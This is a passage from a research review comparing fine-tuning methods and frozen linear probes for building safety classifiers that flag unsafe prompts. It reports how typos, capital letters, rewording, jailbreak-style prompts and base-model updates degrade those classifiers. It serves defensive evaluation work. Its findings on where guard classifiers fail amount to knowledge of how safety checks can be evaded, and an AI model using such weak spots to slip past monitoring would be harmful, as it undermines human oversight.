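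| Pretraining data | Accuracy before | Change, full fine-tuning | Change, head first | Change, LoRA | Change, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7% | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | 57.8% | −5.5 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's collection (400 million) | 60.6% | −38.0 | −36.9 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion) | 61.5% | −38.1 | −37.1 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

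These are absolute losses, because each model could already classify ImageNet pictures before the extra training. The model pretrained on LAION-2B began about 19 points ahead of the ImageNet-1K model and finished about 21 points behind it. In a version of the network that divides each image into larger patches, the loss also grew with the amount of pretraining data when the pretraining method stayed the same, from 7.3 points with 100 million images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion.

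Feature distortion from a random head can't explain this collapse, because the models already had a trained ImageNet head and training the head first reduced the loss by only about a point. The optimiser and learning rate explain much more. Switching the optimiser to AdamW and using a learning rate of 0.00001 reduced the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 points to 4.8, though it and the OpenAI model were still the least robust of the group. LoRA was not reliably safer than full fine-tuning. A LAION-2B model of the design in the table, but with text descriptions of the categories instead of a trained head, lost 52.5 points with LoRA and 37.4 with full fine-tuning. The version with larger patches lost 19.4 points with LoRA and 33.0 with full fine-tuning.

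Small fine-tuning datasets made the damage worse, but this may not apply to safety classifiers, even though their training sets are usually small too. The severe losses occurred only in models that had learned to match images with captions, not in those pretrained on labelled images, and language models learn differently from both. In the hate speech study by Edman and colleagues, a smaller English training set did less harm to performance in other languages.

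Even for images, researchers disagree about which method is more robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven training methods on six styles of image. Training only the head gave the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar styles, 61% on average, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. These figures use each method's best result at any point during training, which favors methods whose robustness peaks early. Kumar and colleagues also expected full fine-tuning to do better when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor, so freezing the network is a good choice only if its features already suit the new task.

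### What the evidence from text adds

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) report the closest match to feature distortion in text models in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They tested whether RoBERTa's features can be used to detect texts that differ from the training data. These texts either came from a new source for the same task, such as Wikipedia comments instead of tweets in toxicity detection, or belonged to a new category, such as an unfamiliar news topic. They set the detector to accept 95% of familiar texts and counted how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted.

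| Features used | New source wrongly accepted | New category wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned, head first | 60.3% | 41.6% |

Fine-tuning made new categories easier to detect but new sources much harder to detect. Training the head first prevented less than half of the damage to source detection. Chen and colleagues then trained probes to recover from the features a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning on film reviews continued, the probes became less accurate, even though the model got better at judging the reviews. Fine-tuning had evidently removed general information about the text.

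Losing this information doesn't necessarily make a classifier less accurate, though. A film review means the same whether it has 19 words or 230, so a model that ignores length may handle both equally well. Similarly, a safety classifier's features might no longer reveal whether a prompt contains typos. That would be harmless, or even useful, if the model still recovered the misspelled words. The study shows that fine-tuning discards information, but it did not test whether this made the classifiers mislabel more texts.

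Researchers have found a pattern somewhat like ImageNet-RIB's in larger language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was over 2% worse on several standard tests. They also added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained for longer, so longer pretraining seems to make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights.

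Springer and colleagues did not see the reversal in OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many weights, when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The reversal may depend on the ratio of tokens to weights. It began in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and OLMo-7B had reached only about 430. Springer and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, so guard models built on small, heavily pretrained models could be at some risk. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder effect. After fine-tuning on one set of conversations, models with longer pretraining kept getting better at predicting similar conversations, but their predictions on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse.

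The size of the training steps seems to explain much of the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at several learning rates, and compared them at points where the models fitted the training data equally well. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their features had rotated further from the base model's. Every model lost some ability even at low rates, which agrees with the worked example, where damage occurs however small the steps are.

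Rofin and colleagues also suggest why longer pretraining increases the damage. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle where the loss curves more steeply, so a fine-tuning step of a given size does more harm. A developer who can't change how the base model was made can still choose a low learning rate when fine-tuning the classifier.

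How a model moves from pretraining to fine-tuning also affects what it forgets. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models forget less of what a later training stage taught them if some of that stage's data was already in their pretraining mix. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from the pretraining task to the new one reduces the harm from long pretraining, as does replaying a fixed share of pretraining text throughout. But the language-model studies mostly measure general ability, and none of them tests a safety classifier on typos. In the image experiments of Andreassen and colleagues, replay preserved performance on the old task but not the extra robustness on the new one. A guard model could likewise remain good at predicting ordinary, untidy text and still give the wrong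 safety label when a prompt is misspelled.

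## Does it matter whether one trains a classification head, a LoRA adapter or all the weights?

On familiar prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce equally accurate safety classifiers if the developer tunes the learning rate for each. Neither is reliably more robust. In a controlled comparison that included prompts in capitals, these harmed LoRA more in one type of network and full fine-tuning more in another. The type of network and the text the model learned to write mattered more than the choice of method.

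### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same prompts

Alderete and colleagues trained two small language models from the Ettin family, which share their pretraining text, tokeniser and number of layers. One is an encoder, in which every token can draw on the whole text, and the other is a decoder, which processes text from left to right and can generate it. The training data was 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public collection of prompts that annotators labelled safe or unsafe. The main test used 1,709 other prompts from the same collection.

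The decoder had three versions: one used a new classification head, one generated a verdict word, and one generated a verdict word followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't generate text, so it was trained only with a classification head. The researchers trained each version with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using 15 random seeds, or nine for the version that gives reasons. Training always changed the network beneath the head too, so the study doesn't test training a head on a frozen network.

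At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the encoder, compared with 82.6% for LoRA. It also led by just under 3 points on the decoder, both with a classification head and with a generated verdict. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation prompts. Both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate, but LoRA's accuracy fell much more when the rate was too high. At five times the original rate, LoRA scored 68.0% and full fine-tuning scored 83.2%.

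With the best learning rate for each, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test prompts and full fine-tuning 84.1%. Alderete and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 2 points either way. The interval ran from a LoRA lead of 0.75 points to no difference, so the methods were equivalent by this standard. Tuning the rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation across seeds from 2.0 points to 0.65. The researchers did not search for the best rates on the decoder, so full fine-tuning's lead there may also come from a poor choice of rate. Halving LoRA's rate for the decoder with a generated verdict raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

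Other work also suggests that many reported differences between the methods come from tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when each method used its best learning rate. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, the same ratio as in the encoder search. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA's average score on a set of standard language tasks ranged from 55 to 80 depending on the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that improved variants of LoRA perform much like the original when each has a well-chosen learning rate.

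### The same prompts in capitals

Alderete and colleagues also tested the trained models on altered copies of the Aegis prompts. Adding newlines or quotation marks and collapsing spaces did not consistently favour either method. On the encoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.0 to 2.2 points across all eight combinations of these changes. But the published figures are differences between models, so they don't show how much accuracy each model lost.

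Capitals did a lot of damage. The table gives balanced accuracy on the original prompts and on the same prompts entirely in capitals.

| Model and output | LoRA, original / capitals | Full fine-tuning, original / capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6% / 69.0% | 84.6% / 75.3% |
| Decoder, head | 78.0% / 60.5% | 80.8% / 57.6% |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7% / 62.3% | 81.3% / 62.2% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% / 74.4% | 82.6% / 74.1% |

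Every model lost between 8 and 23 points on capitals. On the encoder, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning's lead grew from 2.1 points to 6.3. On the decoder with a head, full fine-tuning lost more, and LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. The study reports no margin of error for the differences on capitals, so this reversal could partly be noise. All these models used the original learning rates, which put LoRA at a disadvantage, and better rates might shrink its larger loss on the encoder.

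The type of network mattered more. With full fine-tuning and a head, the encoder led the decoder by 3.9 points on the original prompts and by 17.6 points on those in capitals. The encoder kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, while the decoder kept a quarter. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the encoder's head averages the final states of all the tokens, while the decoder's head uses only the last token's.

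These results don't show that fine-tuning made the models worse at reading capitals, because the untrained Ettin models were at chance even on the original prompts. Balanced accuracy also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so some of the damage may come from harmless prompts that looked hostile in capitals.

### Prompts from other sources

Alderete and colleagues compared the trained models with Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general chat model that they prompted to act as a classifier. It scored between 76.8% and 78.9% on the Aegis test, depending on how it gave its answer, and most of the trained models scored higher. They then tested all the models on three collections not in the training data.

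WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless machine-written prompts, and most of those in this test were disguised in the style of jailbreaks. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts. OR-Bench has a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for a scene about a scientist's experiments, and a smaller set of harmful ones. The table gives balanced accuracy for WildJailbreak and ToxicChat and, for each part of OR-Bench, the share of prompts flagged as unsafe.

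| Model and output | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless flagged | OR-Bench, harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, head, full | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Decoder, head, full | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
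| Decoder, verdict, full | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 8B, prompted (three formats) | 73.2–77.9% | 78.3–84.0% | 2.0–2.6% | 93.1–94.7% |

Every trained model did worse than Ministral on WildJailbreak and raised at least ten times as many false alarms on OR-Bench. Ministral also caught more than 93% of the harmful prompts, so its low false alarm rate didn't come from labelling everything safe. The training data may partly explain why the trained models did worse, since it repeats many unsafe prompts and is 59% unsafe overall. On WildJailbreak, the decoders that generate a verdict were also handicapped because they read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, and most of the disguised harmful prompts are longer.

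A classifier that flags too many harmless prompts may only need a different threshold. ROC-AUC helps to check this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a harmless prompt scores higher than a harmful one, any threshold that catches the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. Alderete and colleagues could calculate ROC-AUC only for the models with a head, and compared those models with Ministral's scores for the two label words.

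| Test | Ministral 8B | Encoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Decoder, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.871 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.653 |

On WildJailbreak, the decoder trained with LoRA scored harmless prompts above the harmful prompts they were paired with in 44% of pairs, compared with about 10% for Ministral. Changing the classification threshold can't correct these rankings.

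A model with a lower ROC-AUC could still do better at a particular threshold, so the researchers also set each trained model's threshold to catch the same share of harmful prompts as Ministral. The models with a head then flagged 20% to 50% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with Ministral's 5%, and 30% to 87% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 3%. On ToxicChat, the fully fine-tuned encoder raised fewer false alarms than Ministral (4.4% compared with 6.9%), but Ministral raised fewer when the researchers excluded the answers in which it named neither label.

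Full fine-tuning has a higher ROC-AUC than LoRA in every row of the table. These models used the original learning rates, so the comparison is unfair to LoRA, at least on the encoder. The results also varied a lot from seed to seed. For the encoder trained with LoRA, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate on OR-Bench was almost 20 points.

The gap between Ministral and the trained models doesn't show what fine-tuning removed, because Ministral is about twenty times larger, belongs to another model family, and may have seen some of the test prompts in pretraining. The base models that were actually fine-tuned did much worse than Ministral. The untrained encoder scored 50.6% on WildJailbreak, and training improved its score by up to 19 points. It flagged only 1.5% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but also only 1.2% of the harmful ones. These figures depend on the two words used as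 labels, so they may understate what the encoder had learned in pretraining.

### Training a model to give reasons

Training a LoRA model to write a reason after the label improved its accuracy more than switching to full fine-tuning did. With reasons added, accuracy on the Aegis test rose from 78.7% to 82.7% for LoRA and from 81.3% to 82.6% for full fine-tuning, though the second increase is small enough to be noise. To create the training data, Alderete and colleagues gave Ministral each training prompt with its human label and had it write one sentence explaining the label. The decoder then learned to produce the label followed by that sentence.

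The decoder gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict when the classifier is in use. An operator could stop the model after the first word. Any benefit must therefore come from how training on the reason changed the model.

The benefit was largest on unfamiliar or altered prompts. LoRA's false alarm rate on OR-Bench fell from 66.0% to 29.1%, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 81.8% to 88.4%. Its accuracy loss on prompts in capitals fell by about half, from 16.4 points to 8.3, and full fine-tuning's fell by more than half. Full fine-tuning's false alarm rate on OR-Bench fell by 11.5 points, but the rate varied so much between seeds that this could be chance.

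To find out why reasons helped, the researchers retrained the LoRA decoder with three substitutes for the real reasons.

| What the model learned to write after the verdict | Accuracy on Aegis | OR-Bench, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| The reason for a random other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
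| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not improve accuracy, so a longer output alone is not enough to improve it. Reasons from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the accuracy gain, and reasons from random prompts kept 42%. The rest of the gain evidently depended on the reason fitting the prompt.

More surprisingly, a reason from a random prompt gave 59% of the reduction in false alarms, although it contains no useful information about the prompt being classified. Alderete and colleagues point out that the model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then had almost nothing more to learn from it. The random reasons were impossible to predict, so they kept producing a training signal, which LoRA may need more than full fine-tuning does. Writing varied, ordinary sentences may also have kept the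 model closer to its pretrained behaviour, but the study did not measure this.

The accuracy gain may be smaller than it looks, because the LoRA decoder without reasons had a poor learning rate. The gain shrinks from 4.0 to 2.3 points when measured against the version trained at half the rate, although the researchers did not retune the model with reasons. They also trained the substitutes with a later version of their software, and they calculate that their conclusion about each substitute could change if the new version shifted results by less than half a point.

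### Does LoRA keep more of the base model?

LoRA might protect the base model's wider abilities even if it makes little difference to accuracy on the training task. The best-known study of this, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama-2-7B on programming or maths and measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

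After training on programming problems, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests, and a LoRA model with rank 64 averaged 50.9%. But the LoRA model learned less. It solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems after four passes through the data, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% after eight. Raising LoRA's rank to 256 closed this gap, and the model still forgot less than the fully fine-tuned one. In maths, LoRA with rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, averaging 56.7% on the three tests against 55.9% for full fine-tuning, which offered the better balance between learning and forgetting.

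Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for a cause in the weights. We can break a weight matrix down into a ranked list of directions, called singular vectors, each with a number for its strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones. The researchers call these intruder dimensions.

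They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at predicting pretraining text. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy. But higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Task accuracy had no significant correlation with the number of intruder dimensions, so it was not a useful sign of them.

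The intruder dimensions appear to cause the forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest one in each matrix to 70% of its strength, a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions kept its accuracy and forgot a third less. This suggests that fine-tuning can damage a classifier's general abilities without making it more accurate. In the encoder search by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA's accuracy hardly changed between an eighth and a half of the original rate. A developer who chose a rate in that range by clean accuracy alone could easily cause needless forgetting, so a lower rate is probably safer.

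Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning when RoBERTa learned six tasks one after another, with a new adapter merged into the weights each time. Intruder dimensions also built up. This could matter for guard models that developers fine-tune again for each new policy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of the original abilities with ordinary LoRA even after a single round of training. Penalising changes to weights that matter for those abilities recovered about 4 points.

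Label noise may also affect the choice. Safety labels are often inconsistent, and 165 prompts in the Aegis training data appear with both labels. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned image models on 5,000 pictures after randomising a fifth of the labels. In three of four networks, rank-1 LoRA had a lower test loss than full training of the same layers, apparently because it had too little capacity to memorise the wrong labels, as higher ranks did. But in the one language model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, full training of the same layers did slightly better than rank 1, so developers of guard models can't count on a low rank to protect against noisy labels.

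*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* also compares the methods, using 231 fine-tuned image models and optimised attacks, which are a harsher test than typos. On one dataset, most methods reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures within 1,000 training steps, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. On a combined score for ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on four of five datasets, and full fine-tuning beat training only the head on all five.

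Methods that train more weights than a head but fewer than full fine-tuning got the best scores. BitFit, which trains only the network's bias terms, scored best on the two easier datasets, and Compacter, which inserts small trainable layers, scored best on the three harder ones. But on pictures in an unfamiliar style, every method that changed the network beneath the head did about equally well. A method's resistance to attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle ordinary variation.

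### Why training few weights can still change a model a lot

The number of trained weights limits what kinds of change are possible, but not how large a change can be. Take a weight matrix W with 1,024 rows and columns, and suppose that training can change only a single number, c, in

W + c·uvᵀ

where u and v are fixed vectors of length 1. An input x now produces an extra output of c(v·x)u. If x also has length 1 and points in the direction of v, the output moves by a distance of c, and nothing stops c from growing.

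Now suppose full fine-tuning changes each of the matrix's 1,048,576 entries by 0.0001. The size of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, 1,024 × 0.0001, or about 0.1. The output for an input of length 1 can't move further than that. With c = 1, changing the single number therefore has up to ten times as much effect as making this small change to every entry.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, which fixed matrices turned into weight changes throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked answers, which is closer to how most safety classifiers learn, raised it to 83%. Some of this improvement may come from learning the expected answer format,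 because the paper also lists another study's evaluation in which the untrained model scored 88.2%. Even so, training 13 numbers changed the model's behaviour considerably.

Full fine-tuning can also make very small changes. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), full fine-tuning of image models on a handful of examples changed the weights in each block by only 0.01 to 0.07, on the same measure as above. It also outperformed the methods that train fewer weights. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) gives some theoretical support for looking at the size of the weight changes instead of the number of weights trained. In its simplified model of a Transformer, forgetting begins once the LoRA update passes a certain size, and it also depends on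 the number of layers.

The direction of the change matters too. In the single-number example, an input at right angles to v is unaffected, however large c becomes. If misspelled prompts have a smaller component along v than correctly spelled ones, training will improve their scores less. Direction also mattered in the worked example of feature distortion, where LoRA's effect on altered spelling depended on its random starting values.

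Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing between equally accurate models by counting intruder dimensions. This requires only the weights before and after training, so a developer could compare safety classifiers without collecting new prompts. But the count predicted forgetting of ordinary text and may not predict errors on misspelled prompts, so the developer would still need to test the classifiers on misspelled prompts.

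## Does freezing the base model and training only a probe keep its robustness?

Freezing the base model keeps everything it learned in pretraining, but a probe trained on clean prompts can still fail on misspelled or unfamiliar ones. In the most direct test, about three small typing errors near the end of a prompt raised a probe's miss rate from 2.6% to 14.6%. The model still interpreted nearly all such prompts correctly, so the probe failed to use information that the model had kept.

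### How a linear probe works

For each prompt, a linear probe takes a list of activations x, usually from one layer, and computes

score = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight per activation, w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b.

If a typo changes the activations from x to x′, the probe's score changes by w·(x′ − x), where w is the probe's weight vector. Even a small change can flip the label if it lies along w, but a change at right angles to w has no effect, however large it is. The frozen model determines how far the activations move, and the probe learns w from the labelled examples, so its robustness depends on both.

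An invented example shows how narrow data can give a bad w. Suppose x1 is 1 for harmful requests, x2 is 1 for prompts worded like the unsafe ones in the training set, and both are 0 otherwise. If the two always occur together in training, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours 0.5 for each. A harmful request in unusual words then scores 0.5 instead of 1, and a harmless request in the usual words scores 0.5 instead of 0, even though the frozen model's x1 separates them.

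### Typing errors

In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi directly tested whether probes on a frozen model are robust to perturbed text. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using clean prompts from 29 datasets. The simplest probe used only the token that ends the user's message. They then took new prompts from the same datasets and added ordinary errors, such as a typo in the last word, a misplaced capital or a changed final punctuation mark.

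At a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of unsafe prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The researchers re-set the threshold for the altered prompts, so a simple shift in the scores can't explain the loss. ROC-AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. In a separate check, a judge model compared Llama's replies to 99 prompts with and without the errors, and found that Llama had interpreted the request the same way in all but one case.

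The position of the errors mattered a lot. A typo rotated the activations at its own token by about 43° to 56° on average, but the rotation fell below 15% of that size within about ten tokens. Errors near the end of a message are therefore a harsh test for a probe that uses only the final token. That probe lost less performance when the researchers put a typo in every second word.

| What the probe uses | Points lost, errors near the end | Points lost, typo in every second word |
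|---|---|---|
| Final token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, weighted equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping the strongest signals | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The last three probes also pass each token through a small neural network. The network alone doesn't explain their advantage, because a similar network applied to the final token lost 12.5 points.

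Moving the probe worked even better. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, trained a probe at the end of that text, and removed the text before the chatbot replied. They trained this probe only on clean prompts too, but it caught 98.7% of the altered unsafe prompts. Evidently, the frozen model had kept the information needed to classify them, and the original probe was poorly placed.

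Switching to a new source of prompts reduced detection far more than typing errors did. When the researchers left a dataset out of training and tested the final-token probe on it, the probe caught an average of 38.9% of clean unsafe prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Typing errors lowered that by another 3.5 points.

The study did not include a classifier fine-tuned from the same Llama model. No published study appears to compare a probe and a fine-tuned classifier from the same base model on the same misspelled, translated or paraphrased prompts, so we don't know which method loses more robustness.

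### Rewording and other languages

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, probes on three of the models caught only 2% to 31% of the requests. Those same three models caught 96.5% to 99.5% when prompted to judge the requests.

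Changing the threshold would not have fixed the worst of these probes. One flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench requests (2%) than of the harmless prompts in another unfamiliar dataset (11%).

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in unsafe prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless sentences correctly. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless sentences from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes evidently relied heavily on phrasing. However, the experiment measured false alarms and did not test how many harmful requests the probes would miss after rewording.

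Probes also did poorly on requests that mix languages, scoring near chance in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Retraining them on ten languages changed the average ROC-AUC by only −0.006. A baseline that scored the prompt together with the chatbot's reply did better by 0.217 on average, though the reply gave it extra information.

Probes can still learn more than vocabulary. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.873 to 0.886 on prompts from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier.

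A probe may sometimes lack robustness because the frozen model's activations are less informative for perturbed text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish, then trained and tested probes on the altered versions. ROC-AUC still fell as the text became less like pretraining text. The probes had seen this kind of text in training, so the activations themselves probably separated true from false less well. Freezing the model preserves this weakness, which fine-tuning could in principle repair. Probes for harmful requests may be less affected, since a model can often recognise such a request without recalling an exact fact.

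### Harm, or the appearance of harm?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a harder test of whether probes detect more than the words in a prompt. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the same alarming words in both groups. For example, one safe prompt asks how to "kill" a computer process. Tsatsos tested the probes on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, and then on OR-Bench.

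| Classifier | ROC-AUC, XSTest | ROC-AUC, OR-Bench | OR-Bench, harmless flagged | OR-Bench, harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 67% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 59% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 70% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 81% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The probes beat the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench. Another text-only classifier, which counted single words, scored 0.679 on XSTest.

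The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. The small fine-tuned classifiers that Alderete and colleagues tested had the same fault, flagging 27% to 66% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. The models and training data differ too much for a direct comparison, but freezing the base model doesn't prevent the problem.

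Thresholds did not carry over between the datasets either. When Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, which received lower scores.

### Changing the model under the probe

Activations also change when a developer updates the model, and the same formula applies. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

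The safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet ROC-AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A probe can still separate safe from unsafe prompts after a rotation of this size. If the scores of the two groups form equal bell curves, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between them by cos θ. At 35°, the probe keeps 82% of that distance, which would lower a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to w.

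Sahoo, Jain and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026). They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, defined as a model's final-token activations scaled to length 1. A simulated drift of 0.02 lowered ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is chance. The classifiers' confidence remained high, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%.

The paper describes this drift as about 1°, but its formula for random drift adds separate noise to every coordinate. With a standard deviation of 0.02 and 1,024 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about

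0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about 33°, the angle whose tangent is 0.64. Noise with a total length of 0.02 would rotate it by about 1°. Noise of 0.02 per coordinate is large because a typical coordinate of the embedding is only about 0.03.

Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse for a shift with a fixed total length. This is hard to explain because the shift adds the same vector to every embedding. Apart from a small effect of rescaling, every score should therefore move by the same amount, and ROC-AUC should barely change.

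The size of the drift doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the reasoning models' activations for individual prompts differed from the base models' by roughly 16° to 38° on average, which is similar to the simulated drift. Whether similar texts' activations move together probably matters more. Independent noise moves each text's activations in a different direction and scrambles the scores, whereas a model update may move those of similar texts in the same direction.

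The papers' results are therefore compatible. Large random noise can destroy a probe, but the real updates Tsatsos tested did not. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the real numerical noise from changes in batch size and precision and found that it flipped fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' classifications of prompts.

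Real updates to the base model can change a probe's false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the base model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although ROC-AUC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any test. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine tests of the first phase and needed no new labels.

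### Frozen and refitted probes after fine-tuning

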